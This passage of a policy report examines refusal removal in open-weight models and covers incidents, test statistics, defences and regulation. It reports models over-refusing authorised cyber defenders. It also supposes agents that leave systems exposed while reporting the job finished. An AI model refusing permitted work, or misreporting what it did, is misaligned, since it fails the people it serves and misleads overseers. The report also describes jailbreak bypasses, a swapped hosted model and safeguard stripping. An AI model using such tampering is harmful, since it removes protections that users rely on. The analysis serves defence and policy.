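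A service that advertises a model without restrictions may not be using an altered model. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals as having no filters or guardrails. Researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, found that the service was reselling access to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a bypass applied. Crimes committed with that chatbot would be evidence about bypasses and xAI's control of its own service, not about altered open-weight models.

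### Evidence of misuse

The clearest incident involving an altered model is a break-in at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open-weight models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that an intruder replaced the company's copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 8 November with one altered to remove its refusals. The altered copy answered customers until 10 November. The company later tested it and found that it refused almost nothing, but that its scores on two tests of ability had not changed.

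Customers who checked only whether the model still performed its usual tasks would therefore not have noticed the change. A business that relied on the model's refusals, such as one running a public chatbot, would have lost them for more than two days without knowing. The incident shows that altered weights can reach people who never chose them, which is a separate problem from someone using an altered model to plan an attack.

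There is little evidence of that second kind. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu published it. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, since anyone with enough hardware could by then have run the model, which was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

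A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has misused GLM-5.3. Attackers may need months to carry out a successful attack with a new tool, and victims may discover a break-in long after it happened. Attribution is also harder than for a closed model, whose developer can search its records for criminals' requests and close their accounts. If criminals run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, Zhipu has no records to search, and an investigator who recovers the malicious code may have no way to tell which model wrote it or whether that model had been altered.

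## What the findings mean for defences that rely on refusals

Refusals in an open-weight model help prevent accidents and casual misuse, but they don't stop someone who is willing to alter the model, download an altered copy or pay for access to one. It matters little whether removing one category of refusals leaves the others intact, because anyone who can remove a model's cyber refusals can usually remove the rest. Defences against serious attacks therefore have to work even when the attacker's model complies with every request.

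### What each party can still count on

A developer can rely on refusals only for people who use the model as published. Before releasing the weights, it should assume that some users will soon have a version that refuses nothing, and find out how much that version could help them cause harm. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss.

A company that hosts a model has more control. The policy explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that a host can see what people ask and flag suspicious patterns, while a copy on a private machine usually leaves no such record. A host can also filter requests and stop customers from writing the start of an answer. But it needs to check that it is still serving the right weights. Sending the model a few dozen harmful requests every hour would probably have revealed the swap at Prime Intellect much sooner.

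Governments can regulate developers before release and hosts after it, but they have little power over copies people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at that stage, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate, since few people own machines that can run a model as large as Kimi K3.

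An organisation under attack cannot count on refusals to protect it, because the attacker chooses the model. Refusals may also hurt the organisation if its own staff rely on a model that declines to help them respond to the attack.

Preventing a serious attack therefore depends on several parties. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to such an attack.

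### Testing each category before release

A developer that removes its own model's refusals before release can see what the model would do for someone else who removed them. It should report the results for each harm category separately, because an average can hide a dangerous one. Suppose experts test the altered model on ten subjects, with equal numbers of requests. They find useful help in 2% of the answers on nine of the subjects and in 40% of the answers on biology. The average is

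(9 × 2 + 40) / 10 = 5.8%

A developer might accept 5.8%, although the biology result alone could be a good reason not to publish the weights.

Each category also needs enough requests. If a model gives no useful help on *n* requests, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 30 requests this is 9.5%, and with 300 it is 1%. A test set of 1,000 requests that includes only 30 about biology therefore says little about biology, even if the model fails on all 30.

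The developer should also try more than one way of removing refusals. The newer Gemma model that Young tested still refused many malicious-code requests after one method and almost none after another. The developer should test safeguards category by category too, because hardening a model in one category can weaken its refusals in others.

A developer could also fine-tune its model to remove only the cyber refusals, then measure how often it still refuses biology requests. This would show what a security company is likely to produce when it adapts the model. Developers already have the model, the test requests and staff who can judge the answers.

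### Refusals that block defenders

The best evidence that refusals hinder defenders comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI. They analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so ideally the models would have refused none of them.

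The researchers used text patterns to identify refusals. They counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on. The table gives the results for each model and for the tasks with the highest and lowest rates.

| Requests | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2 |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5 |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2 |
| To Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | 6.6 |
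| About hardening a system against attack | 43.8 |
| About analysing malware | 34.3 |
| About assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7 |
| About responding to an incident | 18.9 |
| About reading system logs | 0 |

The models refused most often on tasks where defenders have to discuss attacks in detail. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Removing the mention without changing the task lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%.

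They suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make false ones.

The highest rate, 50%, was for requests that both used attack vocabulary and mentioned authorisation, but very few requests did both. If a share *x* of all requests used attack vocabulary, then

30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2

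which gives an *x* of about 5%, or roughly 120 requests. A similar calculation suggests that only about ten of these also mentioned authorisation, so the 50% figure probably represents about five refusals.

Attack vocabulary also accounts for only a small part of the problem. Of the models' 291 refusals, about 37 were for the 120 requests that contained it. When the researchers trained classifiers to predict refusals, one that used the meaning of the whole request scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing, while one that used only attack vocabulary and mentions of authorisation scored 0.572. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that broadly resemble harmful ones, so a defender cannot avoid refusals just by choosing different words.

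All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising legitimate work. Llama 3.3, the only one of the three that a security company could download and edit, refused the least, at 6.6% of requests. Removing its cyber refusals would therefore help with about one request in 15. Companies that test clients' systems by attacking them probably meet more refusals than these students did, but the study did not include such companies.

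### For and against removing only cyber refusals

Attackers can choose a model that refuses nothing, while most companies use ordinary models and have to work around refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that this imbalance could get worse as both sides use AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent might leave a system exposed and still report that it finished the job. With selective removal, a security company could avoid these failures without also producing a model that helps with biological weapons.

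The most obvious objection to the edit is that it helps attackers as much as defenders. It removes refusals by subject, and the subject is the same whether someone plans to fix a flaw or exploit it. The edit may also weaken other safeguards, as happened to chemical and biological refusals in the 24-model experiment.

Supporters can reply that criminals don't need to wait for a security company's edited version, because fully uncensored models are already available. This reply is strong for attackers who know where to find those models. It is weaker when a new model is much better at hacking than any uncensored one, until someone uploads an uncensored copy of it.

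The reply also weakens the case for selective removal, because a security company could download an uncensored model too. The main advantage of a selectively edited model is the refusals it keeps. These might stop an employee who asks a dangerous question on impulse, or an agent that reaches a dangerous subject by accident, but they would do little against someone prepared to switch models. Whether selective removal is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm comes from people who would give up after one refusal, and no one has measured that.

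A company can avoid much of the risk by keeping the edited weights private, as Hadetskyi and colleagues did. It can then check who uses the model and filter requests on other subjects. If it published the weights, it would lose both protections.

### Defences that do not depend on refusals

Several other defences still work when a model refuses nothing, but most of them suit either cyber or biology better than the other.

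| Defence | Helps in cyber? | Helps in biology? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Little, on current evidence | Yes, in small models | Retraining or web access can supply the missing facts |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes | Ends when the developer publishes the weights |
| Vetted access to hosted models | Yes | Yes | Does nothing about models already published |
| Screening DNA orders | No | Yes | Covers only attacks that need made-to-order DNA |
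| Faster patching | Yes | No | Cannot fix flaws that defenders have not found |

Data filtering, which has worked better for biology than for hacking, is the only one of these that stays with the weights after release.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later, if at all. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In those eleven days, the British and American governments published their cyber tests, but no comparable government assessment of biology appeared. A longer delay would help only if someone used it to test the other categories and the developer was willing to act on the results.

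Vetted access means giving approved users a hosted model with fewer restrictions. This could solve the problem of models refusing users who say they are authorised, because the host can check a customer's identity and employer separately instead of relying on the model to judge a claim in the request. OpenAI already offers approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a hosted model that rarely refuses them.

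But the customer then depends on whoever controls access. Anthropic and OpenAI originally chose who could use their strongest cyber models, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes two people familiar with the matter who said in July that the government had begun making this choice. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. A security company that works outside the United States, or that cannot send its clients' data to another firm, might still prefer to have its own copy of a model's weights.

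Screening of DNA orders works at a later stage. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This helps no matter which model, if any, advised the customer. But a buyer may be able to find a supplier that doesn't screen, and a program that looks for close matches can miss a redesigned toxin with an unfamiliar sequence. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons or pathogens obtained from nature or a laboratory.

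Patching is the closest equivalent in cybersecurity. Once an organisation has installed the fix for a flaw, no model can use that flaw against it. The danger is greatest between the announcement of a flaw and the installation of the fix. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success at exploiting recently disclosed flaws suggests that attackers may now need much less time to exploit a flaw after it is announced. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. Patching cannot help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so organisations still need to limit what an intruder can reach and to detect break-ins quickly.

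### The dispute over publishing weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that they make research possible. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction without access to models' internal activity, and most research on making refusals harder to remove needs the same access. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, whereas they can lose access to a closed model, as Agarwal did.

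Open-weight models also help with privacy, because a hospital or a security company can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone else. No company or government can later withdraw the model, which makes it more reliable for the user and spreads control over AI more widely.

That permanence is also the main argument against publishing weights, because a developer that discovers a serious danger after release cannot withdraw them. Nobody can monitor all the copies, and Casper and colleagues add that responsibility for harm is harder to establish when several parties have modified and redistributed a model. Misuse of open-weight image models is well documented, and altered versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

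The two sides disagree partly about what to compare a release with. OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with models already available, but that comparison can miss the danger that builds up over many releases. The research and privacy benefits do not always require the most capable model. Arditi and colleagues, for example, made their discovery with models that were already behind the best of their time.

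The case for publishing is therefore strongest when the model would add little danger in any category even without refusals, and weakest when it would be the first freely available model to give expert help with a mass-casualty attack. Between these extremes, a developer has to weigh widespread benefits against a harm that may never happen but that the developer could not undo.

### What the rules require

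The European Union's AI Act has rules that bear on tampering. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and regulators can also designate smaller models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models have to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights under an open-source licence. They also apply to foreign companies that make a model available in the EU, including as a download. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

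A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of risk. Developers that sign the code promise safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. They also promise to test their models as skilfully as likely misusers would and, in most cases, to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards.

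Under the code, signatories have to judge four broad categories of risk separately: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A good result on manipulation therefore cannot make up for a bad one on cyberattacks. But the last category covers four kinds of weapon, so a developer that averaged results across them could still hide a failure in one, such as biology. The code sets no pass mark for tamper resistance, and each developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk.

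The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral as signatories, but not Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law, and can show in other ways that they do.

People who remove refusals from someone else's model mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The longest retraining run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, roughly 260,000 times less, and editing out refusals can take even less. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

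Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open-weight model might remove the official download and stop companies from hosting the model in Europe, but it would not delete the copies on people's own machines.

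US federal policy is much less demanding of open-weight developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber abilities. In August the administration exempted American companies' open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the government may review them later if their abilities increase sharply. By then, people may already have downloaded the weights.

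Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions tampering. The US government also had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower approach that includes limits on government purchases and support for American alternatives. Purchasing limits may protect government offices that would otherwise use these models, but they don't affect criminals who download them.

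China's main rules on generative AI concern services more than weights. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 cover services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Under a 2024 technical standard on the security of these services, providers are asked to show that a model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of acceptable questions. The 95% threshold applies to the sample as a whole, so a model could pass even if it answered every question in a category that made up 4% of the sample. Neither document specifies how well refusals must survive changes to the weights.
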